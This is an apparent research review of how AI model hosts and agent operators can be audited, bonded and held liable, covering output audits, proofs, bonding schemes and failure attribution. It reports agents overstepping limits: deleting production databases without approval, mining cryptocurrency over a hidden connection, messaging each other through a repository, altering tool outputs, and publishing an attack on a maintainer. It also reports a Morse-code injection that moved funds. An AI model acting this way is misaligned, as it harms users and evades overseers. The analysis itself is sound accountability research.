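Most customers don't get fingerprints or seeds. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing. Another test, a statistical comparison of two sets of outputs, also did no better than chance when the host substituted a quantized model on 20 percent of requests.

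*API-TAIL* (2026) does considerably better. It scores how surprising each reply would be if the promised model had written it. An honest host's settings shift all the replies together, so the method adjusts for a common shift and then counts the replies that still look odd. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 services that the researchers judged honest. When a substitute model answered 10 percent of requests, the audit caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, the audit never caught it.

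Even a decent test can give weak evidence about a particular host. Suppose 50 hosts in 1,000 cheat, and an audit flags 69 percent of cheating hosts and 6.9 percent of honest ones. It would flag about 35 cheating hosts and 66 honest ones, so a flagged host would be innocent about two times in three. One flag therefore wouldn't make guilt "more probably true than not true". Failing a second audit with fresh prompts would raise the chance of guilt to about 84 percent if the errors were independent. But an honest host with an unusual setup might fail both audits for the same reason.

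The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78 percent of full substitutions and only 8 percent of small temperature changes. But it also flagged the promised model 61 percent of the time when someone changed only how much it reasoned before answering.

Closed models have secret weights, so an auditor has no copy to compare the service against. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) audits resellers by using the developer's own service as the reference instead. *From Models to Services* (2026) concludes that if the developer is the suspect, statistical audits can only compare the service with its past outputs. This may reveal a change, but not whether the service was running the promised model to begin with.

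### Making the host prove its innocence

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the weights, so it could also work for closed models. The obstacle is the computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation needed by proving only a random sample of requests. A host that cheats to save money has to cheat fairly often, so a small sample should catch it. If it cheats on 5 percent of requests and has to prove 100 random ones, the chance that all 100 are honest is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. But a host that tampers with a single important answer would almost certainly go undetected.

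*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples parts of the model instead, and includes one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its proofs cover a copy of the model converted to simpler arithmetic, and they can't show that the copy behaves like the original. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove what a commercial service runs, including hidden prompts, with proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. These proofs would still allow a small share of the computation to fall outside the rounding tolerance.

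Attested hardware adds much less overhead. Some recent Nvidia chips have a protected area that can issue a signed statement of which software and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by about 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15 percent with one. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the host has to agree to offer the service.

An honest host can use a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation to show that it ran the promised model. A dishonest host can simply fail to produce either, and that failure doesn't prove that it ran a different model. The terms of a bond would therefore have to penalize the failure itself, much as some blockchains take stake from validators that miss a deadline.

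| Method | What it can show | Strong enough to slash? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical re-run (EigenAI) | The output differs from the promised model's | Yes, if two thirds of the verifiers are honest |
| Refereed dispute (Verde) | Which host got one operation wrong | Yes, if the hosts disagree |
| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | Whether the promised model processed the text | Risky, because customers may be able to trigger failures |
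| Comparison with a shared seed (DiFR) | The setup probably differs from the agreed one | No, but useful in a contract dispute |
| Text-only audit (API-TAIL) | Too many replies look odd | No, but useful in a contract dispute if repeated |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The host ran the committed computation | Yes, for a missing proof, but currently too slow |
| Attested hardware | The chip loaded the promised model | Yes, for a missing attestation, if the chip is secure |

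### Networks that already take bonds

At least one live network has penalties for wrong computation. Gonka is a blockchain network whose members run AI models on their own machines, according to its *FAQ*. Gonka's *Collateral* states that a member can lose part of its deposit for an invalid result, at most once per epoch, and separately for downtime. Members no longer have a grace period without deposits. The page explains how to search the ledger for slashes but doesn't give a count. There seems to be no well-known case of any network slashing a member for running the wrong model.

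Other projects are less advanced. According to *network security*, Inference.net's test network can slash only the operators' own stake, and no sooner than a day after halting them. EigenCloud launched EigenCompute, its service for running whole agents, with security from attested hardware alone and postponed stake-backed security.

Taking only part of a deposit also weakens the deterrent against cheating again, a problem Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) analyse in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. Suppose a host has staked $10,000, verifiers check one request in 100, and each proven fault costs 20 percent of the remaining stake. The expected penalty for cheating once is 0.01 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $20, so cheating doesn't pay if it saves less than $20. After the first conviction, the stake falls to $8,000 and the expected penalty to $16, but the saving stays the same.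 Cheating that saves $19 each time therefore loses money on average before the first conviction and makes money after it.

Shang and colleagues modeled the rules of three such systems, including EigenAI, and estimate that hosts could earn 1.5 to 8 percent more by cheating than by working honestly. Taking a host's whole stake would remove that advantage. So would expelling a host at its first proven fault, as Ethereum does with validators, provided it couldn't return under a new name.

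### The right model can still be wrong

If the bookkeeping agent's host passes all these checks, the wholesaler knows that the promised model, given that prompt, wrote the command that deleted the customer table. The table is still gone, but the host kept its promise and did not substitute a cheaper model.

Repeating the computation can't reveal a mistake made by the model itself. Alves and colleagues suggest using their system for rulings on insurance claims, where both sides need to trust the result. If the model misreads a claim and rejects it, every honest verifier will reproduce the misreading byte for byte, and the committee will uphold the rejection.

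## Which agent actions can be judged from records and paid for from a bond?

The agent's model ran exactly as agreed, so a bond can cover the deleted customer table only if the operator also promises something about what the agent does. Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a system that uses such a promise. They call it verifiable agent insurance, although no insurer takes part and the operator pays claims from its own deposit.

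### Promises that a program can check

A promise consists of a rule, its settings, a payout and a reserve. The rule is a small program that reads the execution trace and returns either "satisfied" or "violated". For the bookkeeping agent, the rule might require approval before every destructive command, and the settings would list the commands that count as destructive. The operator might set the payout at $2,000 and deposit a reserve of $20,000 with a program on a blockchain. The blockchain also stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the operator can't weaken them later without registering a new promise.

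The researchers wrote five rules:

| Rule | What it requires | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Permission before each destructive command | The command and a matching approval |
| Scope | Actions only in permitted places and conditions | The target and the state of the system |
| Payment | Approved merchants only, and no payment above a cap | The merchant and the amount |
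| Recipients | Outgoing data only to recipients on a list | The recipients and any changes in permission |
| Action limits | No more than a set number, total or repetition of actions | The calls, results and amounts |

Suppose the wholesaler starts a session with the bookkeeping agent. The harness ties each approval in the trace to the exact call it covers, so permission to delete one duplicate invoice doesn't allow the agent to delete the customer table. After every entry, the recording software signs a hash of the trace so far and sends it to the wholesaler's computer. By default, it also posts a hash to the blockchain after ten new entries or thirty seconds.

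In this example, entry 41 is the command that deletes the customer table, and no approval precedes it. The wholesaler notices that its customer records are gone and files a claim. It names the session and the promise, attaches its latest signed hash and posts its own $200 bond. The blockchain program sets aside $2,000 from the reserve. The operator has three days to send the trace to the verifier, an independent party that both sides trust. The verifier checks the trace against the hashes, runs the rule and finds no approval for entry 41. The wholesaler receives $2,000 and gets its $200 back. If the verifier had found a valid approval, the operator would have received the $200.

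An operator that sends nothing, or sends a trace that doesn't match the hashes, loses the dispute as if the agent had broken the promise, so it gains nothing by hiding a bad log. But a payout then doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong, because the operator also pays if its machine crashes and loses an entry for which the customer holds a signed hash.

Hua and colleagues filed sixteen test claims on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum, acting as the customer. In two of them, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder, and the operator had deleted the trace entry recording this before posting any hash that covered it. The verifier found no violation in the claim that lacked a signed hash from the customer, but the customer won the other because the trace did not match the signed hash. An operator might also run a command and never sign its entry, so before each call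 the software signs an announcement and waits until the customer's computer has stored it.

These protections apply only after an entry exists. The recording software runs on the operator's machines, and the design assumes that the operator installed it unchanged at every point where the agent can act. If an agent hands part of a job to a second agent that lacks the software, there is no record of what the second agent did. The design also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the harness, even though Hua and colleagues cite an investigation in which OpenAI's agents altered what their tools returned.

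### How many violations the rules catch

The researchers tested the rules on three benchmarks. AgentDojo gives agents office and banking tasks and plants malicious instructions in the material they read. In τ³-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop under a written company policy. ClawsBench uses simulated workplace software, and its tasks were run with OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. The researchers also ran versions of the last two benchmarks that recorded more facts as separate, structured entries.

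| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with structured records | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not retested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 in both versions |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 51, then 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 6.7%, then 7.4% |

AgentDojo raises the total because it supplies 60 percent of the violating runs and its attacks are easy to catch. They typically send money or data to someone who isn't on the list of permitted recipients. One rule banned the exact phishing link that the attack used, which a real operator wouldn't know in advance. The 18 percent on τ³-bench is probably closer to what an operator could expect today from an ordinary company policy and ordinary logs.

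Most of the improvement on τ³-bench came from giving the agent a tool for requesting approval, which recorded the customer's "yes" as an entry tied to one exact call. Rules that checked those approvals caught violations in 136 runs. In 81 of the runs that the rules still missed, the violation depended on whether the agent's statements to the customer had any basis in what the customer had said or the tools had returned. Better records won't catch these violations, because somebody has to read the conversation to identify them.

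The figures also depend on who decided what counted as a violation. AgentDojo checks automatically whether an attack succeeded, but on the other two benchmarks three language models labelled every run and the majority decided. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each, and their agreed labels matched the models' on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. The models had caught only one of the five violations that the people found in the ClawsBench sample, so the score of three out of eight is very weak evidence. An alarm can also be right that a run broke a promise but wrong about which one. In 5 of the 49 runs that the rules first caught on τ³-bench, the broken rule wasn't one that the models had marked.

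Fifteen of the 22 false alarms arose because the user gave permission in ordinary prose. In one run, a user asks the agent to send hotel details to their wife and includes her address in the request. The address isn't on the structured list, so the rule flags a violation, and the operator would have to pay even though its agent followed the user's instructions.

As with the audits of hosting companies, false alarms matter much more when violations are rare. On τ³-bench, 84 percent of the runs contained a violation, a rate no business would tolerate. Hua and colleagues don't calculate how many alarms would be correct at a more realistic rate, but suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs break a promise and somebody tests all 10,000 with structured records. The rules would flag about 80 of the 100 bad runs and about 733 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

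Customers would mostly file after noticing damage, which improves the odds considerably. But on these numbers, a customer who filed after a random session would win about 8 percent of the time. With a $2,000 payout, the customer's own bond would have to be at least $177 for such claims to lose money on average.

### Nine incidents, sorted by rule

Hua and colleagues also went through nine reported incidents and asked which of their rules, if any, would have applied.

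| What the agent did | Rule that fits | What a program could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a production database | Authorization | The deletion had no approval |
| OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta | Authorization | The same, if each deletion was a separate tool call |
| An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wiped a user's home folder | Authorization, in part | Nobody approved the shell command |
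| Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection and mined cryptocurrency | Scope, in part | The destination, if a tool recorded it |
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a software repository | Scope | They wrote to a repository meant for downloads |
| Bankrbot transferred tokens from Grok's wallet | Payment | The recipient and amount broke the limits |
| Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens | Payment | The same |
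| An OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public website | Recipients | The website wasn't on the list |
| An agent published an attack on a software maintainer | None | The agent published the text |

Deletion without consent is the simplest case, as long as the harness stores consent outside the conversation. Meta's safety director had told OpenClaw to wait for her approval, and she believes it lost that instruction when it condensed its conversation history. A separate approval record would not have been lost in that step.

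Payments suit a bond even better, because a program can compare a recipient and an amount with a limit, whatever the agent's reason for paying. The same limit would have caught one payment that looks like an honest mistake and another that resulted from a deliberate attack. In the first case, a stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, for about $320. The agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at $450,000. In the second, somebody sent a membership token to the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which widened the wallet's permissions, and then asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. The decoded text was an instruction to transfer money, and Bankrbot, a trading bot with access to the wallet, carried it out.

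Hua and colleagues put the Bankrbot loss at about $150,000. CryptoRank's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain* reports the security firm SlowMist's figure of $174,570 and says 80 to 88 percent of the money came back. If the operator had promised a fixed payout, it would still have owed the full amount.

Shell commands are harder to judge from records because a shell runs whatever text the agent types, and the trace holds that text but not its effects. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, the agent got the location of the home folder wrong and ran a command that deletes everything under a given location. A rule can require approval for that exact command but can't determine which files it will remove, so a user who approved it without spotting the error would have no claim.

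An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a critical article that the maintainer called a "hit piece". A trace can prove that the agent posted the article, but no rule can settle whether the article is defamatory, because that takes judgement. The maintainer also wasn't a customer and didn't know who ran the agent.

A detectable violation may leave no one to compensate. Lobstar Wilde's tokens seem to have belonged to the person who ran it, so a bond posted by the operator would have compensated the operator. The agents at Alibaba and OpenAI were apparently working for the companies that built them, so there was no customer to file a claim. In those cases the rule would only alert people to the violation.

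### Paying for what recovery leaves behind

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system called Recourse that first tries to repair the damage and then pays for the rest. It sorts actions into three classes before the agent may take them. Reversible actions, such as editing a file with a version history, need only an undo. Compensable actions, such as a delete command that removes too many rows from a database with a recent snapshot, do limited damage that can be measured from agreed evidence. Excluded actions, such as data leaks and irreversible transfers, do damage that nobody can reliably limit or measure in advance, and they should require a person's approval.

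The two designs therefore treat payments differently. Recourse would exclude Lobstar Wilde's gift because nobody can reverse it. Hua and colleagues' design can cover the gift because its payout is a fixed sum that doesn't depend on the loss.

For each kind of compensable action, the operator registers a contract that specifies the part of the system and the losses it covers, the recovery method and the payout formula. For the wholesaler, the formula might be ten cents per lost row plus a dollar per minute of downtime, up to $1,000. If recovery leaves 3,000 rows missing after 400 minutes, the wholesaler gets $300 + $400 = $700. It gets nothing for lost orders because the formula doesn't include them.

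After a failure, Recourse tests seven conditions:

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The action stayed within the agreed part of the system | Exclusion |
| The remaining loss is of an agreed kind and has a limit | Exclusion |
| No excluded harm occurred, such as a data leak | Exclusion |
| The evidence meets the agreed standard | Arbitration |
| Somebody attempted the agreed recovery in time and recorded the result | Arbitration |
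| The formula gives a payout from the records alone | Arbitration |
| The bond covers the payout | Arbitration |

A claim that meets all seven conditions settles automatically. In a test with planted faults, the program routed every claim as expected, but the researchers had written both the program and the expected answers.

The standard of evidence has four levels. At level 0, anyone can check the event against public data. At level 1, the company that hosts the affected system, such as a database provider, signs a receipt. Claims can be settled automatically only at these two levels. At level 2, the operator's own software signs the receipt, and the claim goes to arbitration. At level 3, the evidence is the claimant's account of events, and the contract sets a default outcome.

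By this standard, the traces in Hua and colleagues' system would probably count as level 2, because software on the operator's machines produces them. Bindschaedler and colleagues' own tests of Recourse produced only level 2 receipts, because they used local copies of a database, a code repository and a cloud storage service, all under the operator's control. They describe signed receipts from real hosting companies as future work. Automatic settlement for a private database like the wholesaler's is so far only a plan.

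In a simulation, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8 percent on average, give or take 12.6 percentage points, compared with a system that checks permissions and attempts local recovery but pays no compensation. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of that drop. The other 1,332 units, more than half, came from blocking some of the harmful actions before they ran.

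An ordinary escrow account held by a trusted company did exactly as well, because it used the same payout formula. The blockchain adds protection against the company that holds the money. The operator can't refuse to hand over the bond, and outsiders can see and dispute each claim.

### When nobody checks a claim

In Recourse, a claim settles automatically if nobody disputes it within a set period. The claimant states the facts and posts a bond, and anyone who disputes the claim must post another. No program proves the claim, so the system depends on people who find it worthwhile to check.

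Let A be the claimant's bond, γA the challenger's bond, c the cost of inspecting the claim and p the chance that the claim is false. A challenger who is right wins A, and one who is wrong loses γA. Challenging pays on average if

p × A − (1 − p) × γA − c > 0,

which means that p has to exceed (γ + c/A) / (1 + γ).

With bonds of $500 on both sides and an inspection cost of $50, the threshold is (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, so a watcher would have to think the claim at least 55% likely to be false before disputing it. Cutting the challenger's bond to $100 lowers the threshold to (0.2 + 0.1) / 1.2 = 0.25, but also makes harassing honest claimants cheaper. The system can fail entirely for small claims. If the claimant's bond is $40 and inspection still costs $50, a challenger loses $10 even when the claim is certainly false.

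The problem gets worse when most claimants are honest, because inspections rarely find a false claim. If one claim in twenty is false, a watcher who spends $50 on each inspection and wins $500 for each false claim earns back only $25 per inspection on average. The operator has a stronger reason to check because its own deposit is at stake, but it may not bother over small sums either. In the simulation, uncompensated harm was about five times as high when no one challenged inflated claims. When challengers colluded, Recourse wrongly rejected 58 percent of claims.

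A bond can also run out when many failures happen at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues set the bond at ten times the maximum payout, which covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. That may be enough for unrelated accidents, but a faulty update to the bookkeeping agent could delete tables for every customer on the same afternoon.

### Claims that need a judge

When the records don't settle a claim, Recourse is designed to send it to Kleros, an online arbitration service where jurors stake money and the losing party pays the fees. Kleros wasn't available on the researchers' test network, so they used a stand-in and didn't test that part of the design.

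Many proposals for trade between agents let a single evaluator decide instead. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim et al., 2026), a draft standard for paid jobs on Ethereum, has the client put the fee in escrow and lets one evaluator alone mark the job complete. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that the client may choose the evaluator and that the evaluator posts no bond. It also proves that a record containing only a reference to the work and an approval can't be used later to show that the approval was wrong, because the same record can accompany good or bad work.

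Using AI models as judges is cheap, but Sun and colleagues found them unreliable. They collected 120 answers that people had already rated, 72 below an acceptable standard and 48 above it. One small model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the bad answers and failed to approve 19 of the good ones. A larger commercial model from the same family approved 16 bad answers and failed to approve 25 good ones. The researchers then fed the verdicts of 14 models and two panels into an escrow program, which carried out the verdict it received in all 3,840 settlements.

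Adding judges helps less than one might expect if they tend to make the same mistakes. For n judges whose errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / 5 = 1.8 independent judges. In the test, when two models both had to approve an answer, 17 bad answers got through. With a third model and majority voting, 34 got through.

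The judges could post bonds too. Sun and colleagues calculate that bribing t judges costs at least t × q × b per successful attack, where b is each judge's bond and q is the chance of losing it for a false vote. If an attacker needs two votes, each judge has posted $1,000 and the chance is one half, the bribe costs at least $1,000. But q is positive only if someone can prove a vote was false. Questions of taste or defamation may allow no such proof, for the same reason that they make the agent hard to judge. In that case q is zero and the judge's bond does not deter false votes.

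### Self-inflicted claims and idle money

A customer can deliberately make an agent break a promise. Hua and colleagues accept this, arguing that an agent should keep to its rules even when a user tries to trick it. That seems fair for a real violation, but the false alarms are easier to exploit. A customer could give the agent a new address in the chat, ask it to send an email there, and then collect for an unauthorized recipient. The scheme pays only once per promise per session, so the customer would open another session. At $2,000 a time, ten sessions would empty the operator's $20,000 reserve.

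The operator can do the same. If it finds a reliable way to make its agent misbehave, it can file claims from its own sessions and take the reserve back before real customers claim. Hua and colleagues reply that everyone can see when the reserve is empty, so the operator could do this only once before losing its reputation.

Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) proposes capping payouts at the damage an adjudicator finds. Moonbeam plans to sell guarantees for agents' work, so it has a financial interest in the question, but a cap would still remove most of the profit from staged claims. It would also bring back disputes over the size of the loss, which a fixed payout avoids.

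Holding a deposit also costs the operator money. An operator with 500 customers would need a $1 million deposit to pay each of them $2,000 after a faulty update. At $100 a month each, those customers bring in $600,000 a year. If the operator could earn 5 percent on the money elsewhere, the deposit would cost it $50,000 a year, or about 8 percent of revenue. A smaller deposit is cheaper but might leave nothing for customers who file late. A larger one could lead to less honest service. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of agent markets, a larger deposit can make cheating more attractive when locking up the money costs enough.

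Fees are a smaller problem than Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate. They calculate that an uncontested claim would cost $278 on Base, over a quarter of the $1,000 maximum payout, but they assume a transaction price thousands of times higher than Hua and colleagues' measurements imply. At the price those measurements imply, the same claim would cost about three cents.

Nobody has yet worked out what these promises should cost. Hua and colleagues leave open how large the payout and reserve should be. ARS is a similar proposal for reimbursing customers when agents fail, and Fortune (2026) reports that its researchers expect pricing risk to be the bottleneck.

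### Has an agent's operator ever lost a bond?

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the most prominent standard for agents on blockchains, doesn't include bonds. It describes three public registries, for agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of agents' work. A checker could stake money and repeat the job, but the standard treats slashing as "outside the scope of this registry".

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the standard's use on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. People had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3 to 15 percent of entries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and a working service. The researchers found no confirmed deployment of the registry for independent checks outside test networks. Faking or ruining an agent's reputation typically cost less than six cents, which weakens the argument that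 fear for its reputation would stop an operator from draining its own reserve.

Several developers have built the missing part, mostly as demonstrations. One describes AgentBond in the discussion thread for *ERC-8183*. It runs on a test network and pays a forfeited bond to the client after two of three reviewers agree. Bazaar (2026), a hackathon project, automatically refunds buyers from a seller's bond when the work falls short. A developer in the thread for *ERC-8004* says that AgentChain already runs computing jobs with stakes and challenges on Base. This is closer to checking a computation than to judging an agent's conduct. Sun and colleagues also list Olas, a network for agent services, as a bonded registry. Recourse runs only on a test network, and Moonbeam hadn't deployed its own contracts when it published its proposal in September 2026.

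Nine of the sixteen test claims run by Hua and colleagues paid out real cryptocurrency on a public blockchain. Each payout was worth about three thousandths of a cent, and the researchers acted for both sides. There is no sign yet that an independent customer has collected an operator's bond because an agent deleted a database or paid the wrong person.

Low demand may be part of the reason. Moonbeam cites a forum participant who counted twelve requests to resolve a dispute among 96,475 registered agents. The count is second-hand, and many of those agents may have done no work. Moonbeam concludes that people skip optional checks, and argues that payment should depend on those checks.

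## When several models, tools and companies are involved, can the failure be traced to one of them?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. Four companies were involved, so the case is a good test of whether a detailed record can settle who was at fault.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the cloud company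 that hosted the data. The volume held the production database. The backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### Four candidates for blame

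| Candidate | The case against it | Record that would test the case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | Its model chose a destructive step that nobody had requested | The full prompt and everything the model wrote before the command |
| Cursor, the maker of the coding tool | It advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and this one got through | The harness's settings and its log of checks |
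| Railway, the cloud provider | It deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation | The token's permissions and the page on which Crane created it |
| PocketOS, the user | It left a powerful token where the agent could read it | The history of that file and Railway's documentation at the time |

The main factual dispute is about the token. Crane says that PocketOS created it only to manage web domains, and that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A saved copy of the token-creation page would help resolve this more than any log of the agent's actions.

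Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a command sent directly by software took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee quoted the documentation's warning that the command was permanent. The thread helps both sides because it shows that Railway had published a warning and that customers were missing it. By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software. Tom's Hardware read the company's response as an admission of some culpability.

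Opinion outside the two companies was also split. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that people online mostly blamed Crane.

The agent produced what Crane calls a confession. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule it said it had broken. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. The quoted rule bans only destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, whereas the agent had sent a web request to Railway. A program applying the rule literally would find no violation, although most people would probably say the agent ignored the rule's purpose.

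### What a defensible audit needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet to support a defensible verdict. The record of the April deletion meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | Question | The April deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The delete command survives |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Crane describes the task and the failed credential, but not every check or retry |
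| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | Not the git rule, if read literally |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The token identifies PocketOS's account, whoever used it |
| Evidence integrity | Can others trust the record? | Crane published extracts that readers had no means of checking |

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a log shows only that an agent read some customer records and then sent an email. Before that, a policy check may have blocked the agent's first attempt at an email, and a person may have approved a reworded version. If the log omits those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

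Nian and colleagues grade a record's integrity on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the chain. At level 3, a digital signature lets outsiders check the record without trusting the system that made it.

The third condition leads to a small formal result. Checking a rule against a record can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. Nian and colleagues prove that the question is always left undecided when the rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, however many such entries are recorded.

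In the PocketOS case, for example, the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and did not mention the environment. If the rule had been "never delete a production volume", an auditor who saw only commands like this, even a million of them, couldn't tell whether any broke it. With one more field marking each volume as "production" or "staging", the auditor could decide every case.

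Using their own tools, Nian and colleagues made three measurements of how far today's agents are from meeting these conditions. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted whatever the model sent it without checking. These are security flaws rather than gaps in a log, so they are only indirect evidence of how well anyone could audit the projects.

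The second tool intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the rules and signs a record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to answer. It stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only which component made the call, and PocketOS, Cursor and Railway would argue about the full chain of people and programs behind it.

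The third tool works without logs. As each agent writes, the tool slightly biases the agent's choice of words in a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can detect. The researchers could tell from the final text alone which agent had written a given word or part of a word, with 82 to 87 percent accuracy. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identity, accuracy fell to 21 to 25 percent. Accuracy that low might give an investigator a lead, but no insurer or court should rely on it. The method also covers only text, so it can't trace a failure that leaves no text, such as a deleted database.

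### Looking for the decisive error

Many systems divide a job among several agents: one plans, another searches the web and a third writes code. When the job fails, somebody has to read a long log to find out where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. The study collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems, and three experts spent 84 hours marking the responsible agent and step in each.

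The paper's best results for naming the right agent and for naming the right step came from two different methods. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time, but found the right step only about 9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model that read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake found the right step 14.2 percent of the time, but named the right agent only 32 percent of the time.

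Results in 2026 are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its source and forward to its effects. In one log, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The method identified step 16 as the source of the failure, as the experts had. Across all 184 logs, it identified the right agent 72.3 percent of the time and the right step 52.7 percent, ahead of the seven other methods in the comparison.

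Newer models account for part of the improvement. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used only prompting with Anthropic's Opus 5, on what looks like a smaller sample of the same logs. In short logs, the model named the right agent 67 percent of the time and the right step 51 percent of the time. In long logs, it named the right agent 82 percent of the time and the right step 36 percent of the time.

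Deng and colleagues report still higher scores, 85.4 percent for agents and 80.3 percent for steps, on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its makers took successful runs, planted one error in each and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The right answer is therefore known with more confidence, but the planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in the benchmark that help reveal the answer. On other existing benchmarks, always blaming the last step is right 67 to 96 percent of the time, according to a finding cited in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026).

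The 72 percent accuracy is an average over many logs, so it does not by itself show that a finding about one particular log meets the civil standard of more probable than not. If bonds were slashed using the same method, the wrong agent's operator would lose money more than one time in four.

### Why the test can name several culprits or none

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. An error at step t is decisive if

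Z(actual run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

Several errors can pass this test, in which case the researchers blame the earliest. That rule helps a programmer decide where to start repairs, but it is a poor way to decide who pays. In the April deletion, the data would have survived if the model had asked first, if Cursor had blocked the command, if Railway had delayed it, or if PocketOS had used a narrower token. Applied to the companies, the rule would probably pick Railway, because it designed its delete command before PocketOS created the token, but coming first doesn't make Railway's part the worst. How a court would divide the blame is a separate question.

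If two errors are each enough to cause the loss, neither passes the test. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents deletes the customer table and, a minute later, a second agent overwrites the whole database with an empty file. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave the table lost, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues' definition is ambiguous here, because it also includes adjusting the later steps "to ensure correctness". If that adjustment removes the second agent's mistake too, the first agent is blamed for the whole loss.

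Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who separately labeled 289 logs disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60 percent of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code. The paper concludes that several attributions can be valid at once. That works for debugging, but it lets each defendant in a lawsuit call an expert who blames someone else.

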